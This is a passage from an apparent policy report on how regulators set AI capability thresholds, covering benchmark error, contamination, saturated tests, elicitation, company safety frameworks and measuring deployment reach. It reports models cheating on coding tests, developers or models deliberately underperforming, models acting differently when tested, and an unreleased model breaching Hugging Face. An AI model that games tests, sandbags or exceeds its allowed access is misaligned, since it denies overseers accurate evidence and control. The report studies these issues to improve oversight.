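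Luck of this kind affects a threshold based on a reference model less if both models are tested on the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. For two models with true rates near 62%, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 4.9 points on separate sets of 200 questions. On a shared set of 200, it is 3.4 points if their results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5.

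### Leaked questions and faulty grading

Adding more questions to a test doesn't help if the questions are bad. SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming until February 2026. Its 500 bug reports come from 12 public software projects, and a program checks each fix by running tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI, which put the benchmark together in 2024, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores and advised other developers to do the same.

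The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one problem is to improve the handling of type hints, but its tests require a function named "get_annotation", which isn't in the description. Other tests check for more than the description covers. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the description covers only one of them, but a model has to pass the tests for all three.

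Flaws like these lower scores. The 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, well above the earlier estimate of 5% to 10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. If 16% of the problems in a regulator's test were unsolvable, a model that could solve 70% of the sound ones would score under 59% and miss a threshold of 60%. OpenAI's reviewers examined only the problems that were hard for o3, so the share of faulty problems could be higher.

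Contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers, pushes scores up. It is hard to avoid when the test material comes from public websites. Brand and Denain reviewed SWE-bench Verified for Epoch AI and rated its risk of contamination as high. OpenAI noticed the contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention, but the model's written reasoning gave the approximate version of the software that introduced it.

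OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, and in one case Gemini needed only the task's ID. Reciting an answer proves that a model has seen it but doesn't show how much that raised its score. The 31 near-impossible problems make up 6% of the benchmark, which suggests how large the effect could be for GPT-5.2.

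The two faults make each other worse. A model that has memorized the name "get_annotation" passes a test that an equally skilled model without that memory fails. Exposure to the benchmark therefore raises scores most on the faulty problems, and two models of equal ability can end up on different sides of a threshold.

Automatic grading can also be too generous. METR (2026) had four maintainers of software projects from the benchmark review fixes that had passed the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have refused to merge many of the fixes. Sometimes the model passes by cheating, for instance by looking up the human solution in the project's later history. Epoch AI deletes that history and cuts off network access before running the test. METR uses language models and keywords to search its runs for signs of cheating, and human reviewers then decide which runs to rescore.

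Designers can reduce contamination by putting a password on their files or including a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can use to filter the file out of their training data. Both methods depend on developers' cooperation, so keeping the questions private is safer. METR has published only about 15% of its tasks. OpenAI switched to a newer public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its search found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

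A regulator can also compare scores on public questions with scores on hidden ones of similar difficulty. A much higher public score suggests contamination. But with 200 questions in each set, luck alone can easily produce a gap of nearly 10 points, so the comparison will catch only severe contamination unless the hidden set is large. Finding faulty questions requires experts to read samples of both failed and passing answers.

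### Tests that have become too easy

On a saturated test, the strongest models look more alike than they are, so a threshold near the top of the scale misses some systems that belong above it. This happens even with METR's time horizons, which have no fixed maximum.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

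chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for a task, h the model's time horizon and b the steepness of the curve. To find h precisely, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for the model as well as plenty that it can do. According to METR (2026), the whole suite had only about 230 tasks in March, none of them longer than 30 hours.

| Model | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
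|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR (2026) calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random set of the existing tasks, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve. If a draw includes few of the long tasks that the model failed, the estimate rises sharply. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that near-saturation makes the intervals "blow up" and that models in this range are very hard to tell apart. The last two intervals in the table overlap almost completely. When METR added the result for Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

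Such a result can still be enough to assign a tier if the threshold is low. A regulator with a threshold of four hours could safely place Mythos Preview above it, because the bottom of the interval is more than twice that. The same result would not be enough to place the model above or below a threshold of 40 hours, roughly a week's work.

Adding harder tasks can narrow the uncertainty in a time horizon estimate, but it can also change the estimate. When METR increased its long tasks from 14 to 31 in January 2026, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. GPT-5's earlier time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so a regulator with a three-hour threshold would have moved it up a tier even though the model had not changed.

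METR's intervals don't capture some errors. The fitted curve depends heavily on how a model does on very easy tasks, where a few careless failures make the curve shallower. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the time horizon by up to 35%. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but got a time horizon of only 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours. The post warns against drawing large conclusions from only 14 tasks.

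Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this widens the intervals by 14%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is more reassuring for forecasters than for a regulator, because the regulator's threshold depends on the time horizon itself.

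Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A small gain in ability could therefore move a model from one end of that range to the other, which makes the range a bad place for a threshold.

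In November 2026, METR released new results that include much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, a model designs a test for AI models, and METR's researchers score it. They found none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

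Tasks like this give strong models room to improve, but the scores depend on the opinions of a few graders. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Long tasks are also slow to prepare. If two people each attempted 50 32-hour tasks, they would need 3,200 hours of skilled work in total. For the strongest models, a regulator may have to choose between a precise score on a test that is too easy and a rough score on one that is hard enough.

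### Tools, prompts and computing time

A model's score can vary widely with elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out its best performance. Too little effort lowers the score, so this error mostly puts systems in too low a tier. DeepSeek-R1's unfinished answers on GPQA-diamond are an extreme example.

An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and passes back the results of its actions. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, testing environments and token limits that it used for SWE-bench Verified, and the same models scored significantly higher. Epoch AI retested the key models and removed the old results from its default graph. A regulator who compared new models with an old score for the reference model would have raised a false alarm for some of them.

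Prompts can affect scores in less obvious ways. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests that come with the software. Otherwise a model might rename a function while tidying up the code, which could be sensible but would make the official tests fail. For MMLU-Pro, Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most of the best published results come from elaborate set-ups, such as showing the model 32 worked examples and taking the best of eight answers. Results from their own, simpler procedure therefore aren't comparable with those in a company's announcement.

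Computing time can have an even larger effect. Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem in 30% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

A user who can check the answers, for example by running the program the model wrote, can therefore reach 83% with a model that scores 30% on a standard test. The right figure to use depends on the harm. Someone trying to break into a computer network can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, whereas a hospital that uses a model to read test results needs it to be right the first time.

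The right amount of elicitation also depends on the purpose of the tier. The EU's top tier compares models with each other, so consistent elicitation across models matters most. If a tier targets a dangerous skill, evaluators should try about as hard as a determined attacker would, because a low score after a half-hearted attempt is weak evidence that the skill is missing. Even a good attempt goes out of date, since people keep building better tools for models already on the market.

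A simple sign of poor elicitation is that many runs end because the model has reached a limit. Epoch AI allows up to two million tokens per problem, plus 20 million that the model rereads from earlier steps, and has seen models hit these limits only in odd cases such as endless loops. METR first tries each model on a small development set, where its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, and then runs the main test. Keeping the two sets separate matters because adjusting the prompt until the main test went well would inflate the score.

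### Deliberately low scores

Developers usually want high benchmark scores because they help sell the product, but they have a reason to aim for low scores when high ones would put the system in a tier with expensive duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways of lowering a score. A developer could train the model to do badly, either on every test or only on the one where a low score reduces the total most. Or it could leave the model unchanged and test it badly, with poor prompts or tools.

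In their worked example, a developer could keep a model with Qwen2.5-72B's scores out of the higher tier by deliberately lowering its GPQA-diamond score by about 3.5 percentage points. The stepwise screen is even easier to exploit. Gemini 1.5 Flash was well above the overall threshold, but its MMLU-Pro score was less than four points above the cut-off for further testing. Drops of this size look like chance variation on a test of a few hundred questions.

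A developer can also exploit chance variation in test scores without changing the model. The model with a true rate of 62% scores below the 60% line on about 28% of new 200-question batteries. If its developer may take three such batteries and report only the lowest score, the chance that the reported score falls below the line rises to 63%. A regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to register each test in advance and report every result.

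Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several counter-measures:

- *Reputation.* Customers may take a low score as a sign of a bad product, so underperforming has a commercial cost.
- *A ban on training on the test questions*, whether to raise or to lower the score. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could reveal violations.
- *Exact instructions for running each test*, and perhaps ready-made software from the regulator.
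- *Hidden questions.* A model that does much worse on the public questions than on the hidden ones may have learned to fail them.
- *Retesting by the regulator.* If officials get a substantially better result with the methods that the developer says it used, their result counts.

Concern for reputation deters developers from deliberately scoring low on tests of general ability, but it does little to deter them on tests of dangerous skills. Few customers choose a model for its knowledge of viruses, and a company may even win praise for a low score. Exact instructions work well for question-and-answer tests, but Hobbhahn and colleagues admit that agent tests leave more room for deliberately poor elicitation. Retesting is the strongest measure, but the requirement to use the developer's methods limits it. A developer that openly describes a weak set-up would keep its low score, so the regulator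 also needs the power to reject the set-up.

Outside evaluators can also look for direct evidence. Before GPT-5's release, METR had an AI system review the reasoning the model wrote during the tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The method depends on honest answers from the developer and on written reasoning that reflects what the model is doing. METR expected that extending it to more capable models would take considerable work.

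Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, even if nobody trained them to. Their test scores may then not reliably predict how they behave in ordinary use.

### What a score report must contain

A regulator should have the following information before using a score to assign a tier:

- **The model:** its exact version, the date of the test, and whether its safeguards were on or off.
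- **The test:** its version and any questions left out. Epoch AI omits 16 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which changed GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points but could in theory change a score by up to 3.2.
- **The sample:** the number of separate questions, how they are grouped, and the number of runs on each.
- **The uncertainty:** an interval that allows for the grouping, and the chance that the model's true score is on the other side of the threshold.
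- **The set-up:** prompts, tools, token limits, number of attempts, and the share of runs that hit a limit.
- **The comparison:** the reference model's score under the same conditions, with the date of that test.
- **Contamination:** results on hidden questions, and a statement from the developer about any training on the test material.
- **Grading:** an expert review of some failed and some passed answers, the estimated share of faulty questions, and any runs that the evaluators rescored because of cheating.
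- **Headroom:** the share of tasks that the model solved, and the score above which the test is no longer reliable.
- **Independence:** who ran the test, who paid for it, and the results of every other attempt, including those that the developer would rather not publish.

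## Deciding where the line goes

In the 200-question battery example, a model moves into the higher tier once it answers 60% of the questions correctly. The battery itself doesn't determine this threshold. Someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable, work out which score corresponds to it, and specify how sure an evaluator must be before the extra duties apply.

### Starting from a tolerated risk

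The most direct method is to decide how much risk is acceptable and work back to a capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued for it in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a system counts as too risky. A risk threshold limits the risk itself, for example by requiring that a model not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they advised companies to set capability thresholds based on a tolerated level of risk, then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators had the best claim to decide how much risk society should accept.

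*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems against a tolerated level of risk, because laws such as the AI Act give no figure for acceptable risk. The proposal is modeled on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 per hour of operation. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the system must handle. Evaluators would then vary typical inputs at random, record the system's confidence in its highest-ranked wrong answer each time, and use the spread of those values to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. They would not need access to the system's internals. On networks of 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were off by less than 1%.

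This separates the political decision from the measurement, but rare failures are hard to measure. If the true failure rate is δ, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − δ)^n, which drops below 5% when n is about 3/δ. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the aviation figure would take three billion hours. Levy and Perl's method needs fewer trials because it extrapolates from near misses, but it assumes that the system's confidence in wrong answers follows a bell curve or can be transformed to follow one. They concede that this doesn't always hold, for instance when language models read text with random typing errors. Their certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so it would suit an automatic braking system, their case study, far better than a general-purpose model that someone might misuse.

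The risk from misuse is the product of several quantities that nobody knows well. A simple estimate of the extra harm per year is

A × U × D × H

where A is the number of groups that try to build a weapon, U the amount by which the model raises each group's chance of succeeding, D the chance that a finished weapon gets past the defences, and H the harm if it does. Suppose that experts know each quantity to within a factor of three. If their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√4, or nine, in each direction. An estimate of ten deaths a year could then mean anything from about one to ninety. For biology, the best direct evidence about U is the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, and its results are compatible with no effect at all. A tolerated risk can therefore explain what a threshold is for, but it can't yet tell a regulator which score to choose.

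### Asking experts about a borderline system

Examination boards set pass marks without calculating any risk. In the Angoff method, a panel agrees on a description of a candidate who only just deserves to pass. Each member then estimates, for every question, the chance that this candidate would answer it correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these estimates, averaged over the panel. For a 200-question test on biological weapons, the panel would describe a model that can only just give a beginner significant help. If the members' totals average 120, the threshold is 60%.

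A panel can set the line by estimating how a borderline model would answer each test question. This costs little and leaves a record that critics can dispute question by question. But examiners who use this method have taught many borderline students, while nobody on the panel has knowingly worked with a borderline model. Models also fail at things that a person with similar knowledge would find easy, which makes their answers hard to predict.

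The experts will disagree, too. If the totals from nine experts have a standard deviation of 20 questions, their average has a standard error of 20/√9, or about 7 questions. That is 3.3 percentage points, roughly the same as the error from choosing which 200 questions to include. A regulator can check the panel's threshold against models that researchers have tested with real users. If a model scores well above the threshold but hardly helped the beginners in a trial, the panel has probably misjudged the questions or had more skilled users in mind.

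### Lines that follow the frontier

A regulator can compare models with each other, which avoids both the risk estimates and the panel. For example, the top tier might include every model within ten points of the best one on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nobody then has to decide which score is dangerous, and the tier stays small as models improve. This suits a law meant to keep the newest systems under observation in case they bring unforeseen risks.

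The drawback is that the threshold rises with the best score, whether or not society has become better at coping with more capable models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in autumn 2026. If that is the best score, the threshold is 156. If the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year, the threshold will be 170 a year later, and GPT-6 Astra will have left the tier after about nine months without becoming any less capable. On a hacking test with a difficulty of 166 and a slope of 0.1, a model just below the threshold at the start would be expected to score 27%, and a model just below it a year later would be expected to score 60%, yet both would be in the lower tier.

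If a fixed reference model sets the threshold, the capability required stays the same, but more and more models enter the tier, as would have happened by now with GPT-4o as the reference. A regulator can use a moving threshold for general oversight and a fixed one for each hazard. Even the fixed thresholds need occasional review, because a hacking skill matters less once software makers have repaired the flaws it exploits.

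Companies also use a relative standard when they argue from marginal risk, the risk their model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows this with conditions. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to justify proceeding, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. Total risk can rise even if each company's argument is correct, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next company's comparison.

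### Weighing the two errors

Wherever the threshold is, an evaluator will rarely be certain which side of it a system is on. How certain the evaluator has to be depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that the system belongs in the higher tier, M the cost of a missed case and F the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the system in the lower tier has an expected cost of p × M, and moving it up has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Moving it up is the cheaper choice when

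p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > p* = F / (F + M)

With F = 5 and M = 95, p* is 5%, so a system goes into the higher tier once the chance that it belongs there passes 5%. The value of p* depends only on the ratio of F to M.

| Cost of a missed case compared with a false alarm | p* |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times as high | 20% |
| 19 times as high | 5% |
| 99 times as high | 1% |

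A regulator who restricts an AI system only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous is treating the restriction of a safe system as just as bad as the failure to restrict a dangerous one. Few people would accept that when the danger is a biological weapon.

People who use the formula have to state their values openly, but they still have to supply F and M. F is mostly the cost of unnecessary tests and safeguards, which an accountant can estimate. M may include disasters that have never happened, and anyone who sets it high enough can justify putting every system in the higher tier. M should also include only the harm that the extra duties would prevent. If they would prevent half of the 95 units, p* rises from 5% to 9.5%.

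Who weighs the two errors matters because a developer bears most of the losses from a false alarm, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed case. Suppose only 5 of the 95 units of harm from a missed case fell on the developer. If it considered only its own losses, its p* would be 5 / (5 + 5), or 50%, which is ten times as high as society would want. This is a reason not to leave the decision to developers, even honest ones.

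### Adding a safety margin

Suppose that a system belongs in the higher tier if its true rate on the 200-question battery is at least 60%. If evaluators also use 60% as the pass mark, a system exactly at that level will escape about half the time. To miss it only 5% of the time, they have to lower the working line by 1.645 standard errors. The standard error at a true rate of 60% is 3.46 points, so the working line is

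60 − 1.645 × 3.46 ≈ 54.3%

or 109 correct answers in whole questions. The price is more false alarms. A system with a true rate of 55% belongs in the lower tier, but it will now reach the working line about 58% of the time, compared with about 8% before.

A longer test allows a smaller margin. With 1,600 questions, the working line would be 58%, and the system with a true rate of 55% would reach it less than 1% of the time. If the questions come in related groups, so that 200 of them provide only as much information as 67 independent questions, the working line has to fall to about 50%.

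A 5% chance of missing a borderline system is different from a p* of 5%. The margin depends on how likely a given system is to get a certain score, while p* is about the chance that a system with a certain score belongs in the higher tier. To convert one to the other, an evaluator has to know how common higher-tier systems are. Suppose, for simplicity, that every system has a true rate of either 60% or 50%, and that only the 60% systems belong in the higher tier. A 50% system is about five times as likely to score 53% as a 60% system is. If half of all tested systems are 60% systems, a system that scores 53% has a 16% chance of being one of them. That is above a p* of 5%, so it goes into the higher tier. If only one in ten is a 60% system, the chance is 2% and the system stays in the lower tier.

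With a p* of 5%, the working line in this example is 109 correct answers if one system in ten belongs in the higher tier, and 103 if half do. Dangerous models are more common among those left after a good compute filter, so a battery applied to them should have a lower working line than the same battery applied to every model on the market.

### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies mostly define their thresholds in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

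| Company | Threshold | Definition | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them | Filters, access controls, protection against theft |
| Anthropic | New types of chemical and biological weapons | Systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that development now requires | At least equal protection for a wider range of uses |
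| Anthropic | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage | A public account of capabilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Systems that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams | Ambitious security projects, full logs of AI development, outside review |
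| OpenAI | High | Models that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Models that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Capabilities that may bring a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures | Security and deployment measures suited to the level |

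Thresholds defined in words can describe the harm directly, and they still apply after a test has become too easy. But the company has to interpret words like "significantly" and "severe". Anthropic admits that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its misalignment threshold also depends on deployment, so a model could cross it by taking over important work inside an AI company, without becoming more capable.

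Some policies include a safety margin. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep its ordinary safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold, but the phrase doesn't specify a distance. Google DeepMind's framework provides for alert thresholds on its tests, meant to be triggered early enough that a model can't reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

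OpenAI acted on a low probability in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of evaluations and advice from experts, the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused work on the model and collected more evidence. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed OpenAI's response by more than three weeks.

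A missed case from the same summer had more serious consequences: an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring was not running on that model because, by Pachocki's account, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI then announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023. The 2025 version had a gap that had been public for over a year. It defined Critical capability without specifying how OpenAI would respond, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out.

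### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects the rate of AI progress to double and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason. The rate must be double both the fastest that the company sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI and what it would expect without that help.

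Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, which is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. Two such years are equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If computing still only triples in the doubled year, methods must become 27 times as efficient, an improvement that would take three years at the old pace.

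To double overall progress, researchers have to more than double their own speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better methods. Progress then grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes four to nine times as much labour at first, and perhaps ten times after several months, because the easiest improvements have already been made. This rough estimate is fairly close to the speed-up of about twelve times that Anthropic staff informally report. A threshold set at a doubling of progress therefore gives a late warning, and the policy itself mentions that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

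#### When the tests stopped deciding

Anthropic used to test directly whether a model could do its researchers' work. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of those tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the survey because the lowest available answer was "<50% chance". An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Under the error-cost formula, that answer justifies keeping a model in the lower tier only if a missed case is no worse than a false alarm.

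Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR warned that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. In its original review, METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance".

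METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, namely its own tests and the absence, after months of public use, of any credible account of the model automating an important field of research. It also criticised the reasoning behind the threshold, because AI could speed up research dramatically while humans still chose its direction. Anthropic's current definition covers that possibility, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

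#### A factor just below two

With the tests saturated, the decision depended on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. In the public version of the August report, the company stated that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the company also said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

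The review was part of a larger assessment in which METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

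Although the estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two, there was roughly a 40% chance that the true factor was at least two, if the interval is treated as a probability distribution. With a p* of 5%, Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed. Waiting would have been right only if a false alarm was at least two thirds as bad as a missed case. The lower figure of 1.4 is a reason to doubt the 40%, but the chance would have to fall below 5% to change the decision.

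A safety margin leads to the same conclusion. If evaluators want to miss a true doubling only 5% of the time, and their estimates are about as uncertain as METR's, they need to set the working line at a factor of about 1.5. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. Mowshowitz also notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders who saw only public models had reason to think the threshold was further away.

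#### Observed or expected

In early November 2026, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the same policy and METR's public findings and concluded that Anthropic had probably already met it. On 10 November the company amended the filing to declare the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said explicitly that it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones.

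The policy permits this, since either observation or expectation is enough. Including expectation makes sense because security projects take months, and a company that waits for proof of a doubling will start too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test score. The stated basis also matters for judging the August report. If the threshold was met only because of future models, Anthropic's earlier answer can stand, but if the July models had already crossed it, as METR finds plausible, the report missed a case.

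More data might not have settled the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to combine it. Readers of the public version can't assess most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

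Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on the company's risk reports. Now that the threshold is met, the policy requires outside review of any significantly redacted report that covers such models. The reviewers must receive a nearly complete version and may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their disagreements.

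## Measuring how many people a system reaches and how sensitive its uses are

Capability thresholds do not measure who uses a model or what they use it for. A model can be far below every threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons and still do harm on a national scale, because millions of people rely on it or because it helps employers decide whom to hire. Regulators therefore also consider deployment scope, which is how many people a system reaches and how sensitive its uses are.

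### Why an ordinary model can do large-scale harm

Suppose five employers screen job applications with software, and each program wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the programs make their mistakes independently, a qualified applicant who applies to all five employers has a 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000, chance of being rejected by all of them. If all five employers use the same model, and it treats the same application the same way each time, the chance is 10%. Among a million qualified people who apply to all five, the independent programs would reject about 10 from every job, while the shared model would reject 100,000.

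Wrongful rejections total 500,000 either way, so an accuracy test would not reveal the difference. Real cases lie between these extremes, because separately developed models learn from much of the same text and share some of their errors.

Opinions can shift in a similar way. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, worry mainly about biases in how chat assistants select and frame information. A model might tend to argue against regulating AI, repeat gender stereotypes in stories, or mislead people about climate change. Each conversation has little effect, but the effects add up if they push in the same direction. If a model with 45 million users moves one user in a thousand towards a political position, it shifts 45,000 people. If those users were spread evenly over 100 models, each biased at random for or against the position,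 most of the shifts would cancel out, typically leaving a net shift of about 4,500 people.

A system's reach can cause harm even when no user has bad intentions. Röttger and colleagues doubt that reach alone could cause a catastrophe, but they think it is almost certainly causing harm already. They support this with examples rather than measurements of changed opinions, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

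### How the Joint Research Centre study would count users

Röttger and colleagues define the reach of a model as the number of people who interact with it directly, by giving it an input and getting a response. Typing a question into a chatbot counts, but reading an article that a model wrote or having a spam filter sort one's mail does not. They exclude such indirect exposure, including that of job applicants screened by a model, because otherwise almost every internet user would count toward the reach of every major model.

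People get access to a model either through a user interface, such as a website or an app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The study proposes three monthly counts for each model:

- registered users who send more than N requests through an interface;
- internet addresses that send more than N requests, where an interface requires no registration;
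- registered API users who send more than N requests.

The minimum number of uses for someone to count as a user, N, should be above one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Counting requests instead of users would give too much weight to a few heavy users. Counting API keys would be no better, because one customer can create many keys and use each for several models.

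The companies that give people access to the model would report on it, whether or not they developed it. Each month they would send the regulator a spreadsheet with one line per model, and the regulator would add up the figures for each model across companies. Röttger and colleagues expect a few companies to serve most users, so they would exempt the smallest from reporting. They think a threshold in the thousands of users would leave hundreds of companies that have to report.

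A separate, much higher threshold would determine when a model's reach is reason to treat it as a systemic risk. The study suggests "millions of users" but gives no exact number, because nobody yet knows how many Europeans use each model. Under its proposal, companies would report user numbers for several months before the regulator set the threshold.

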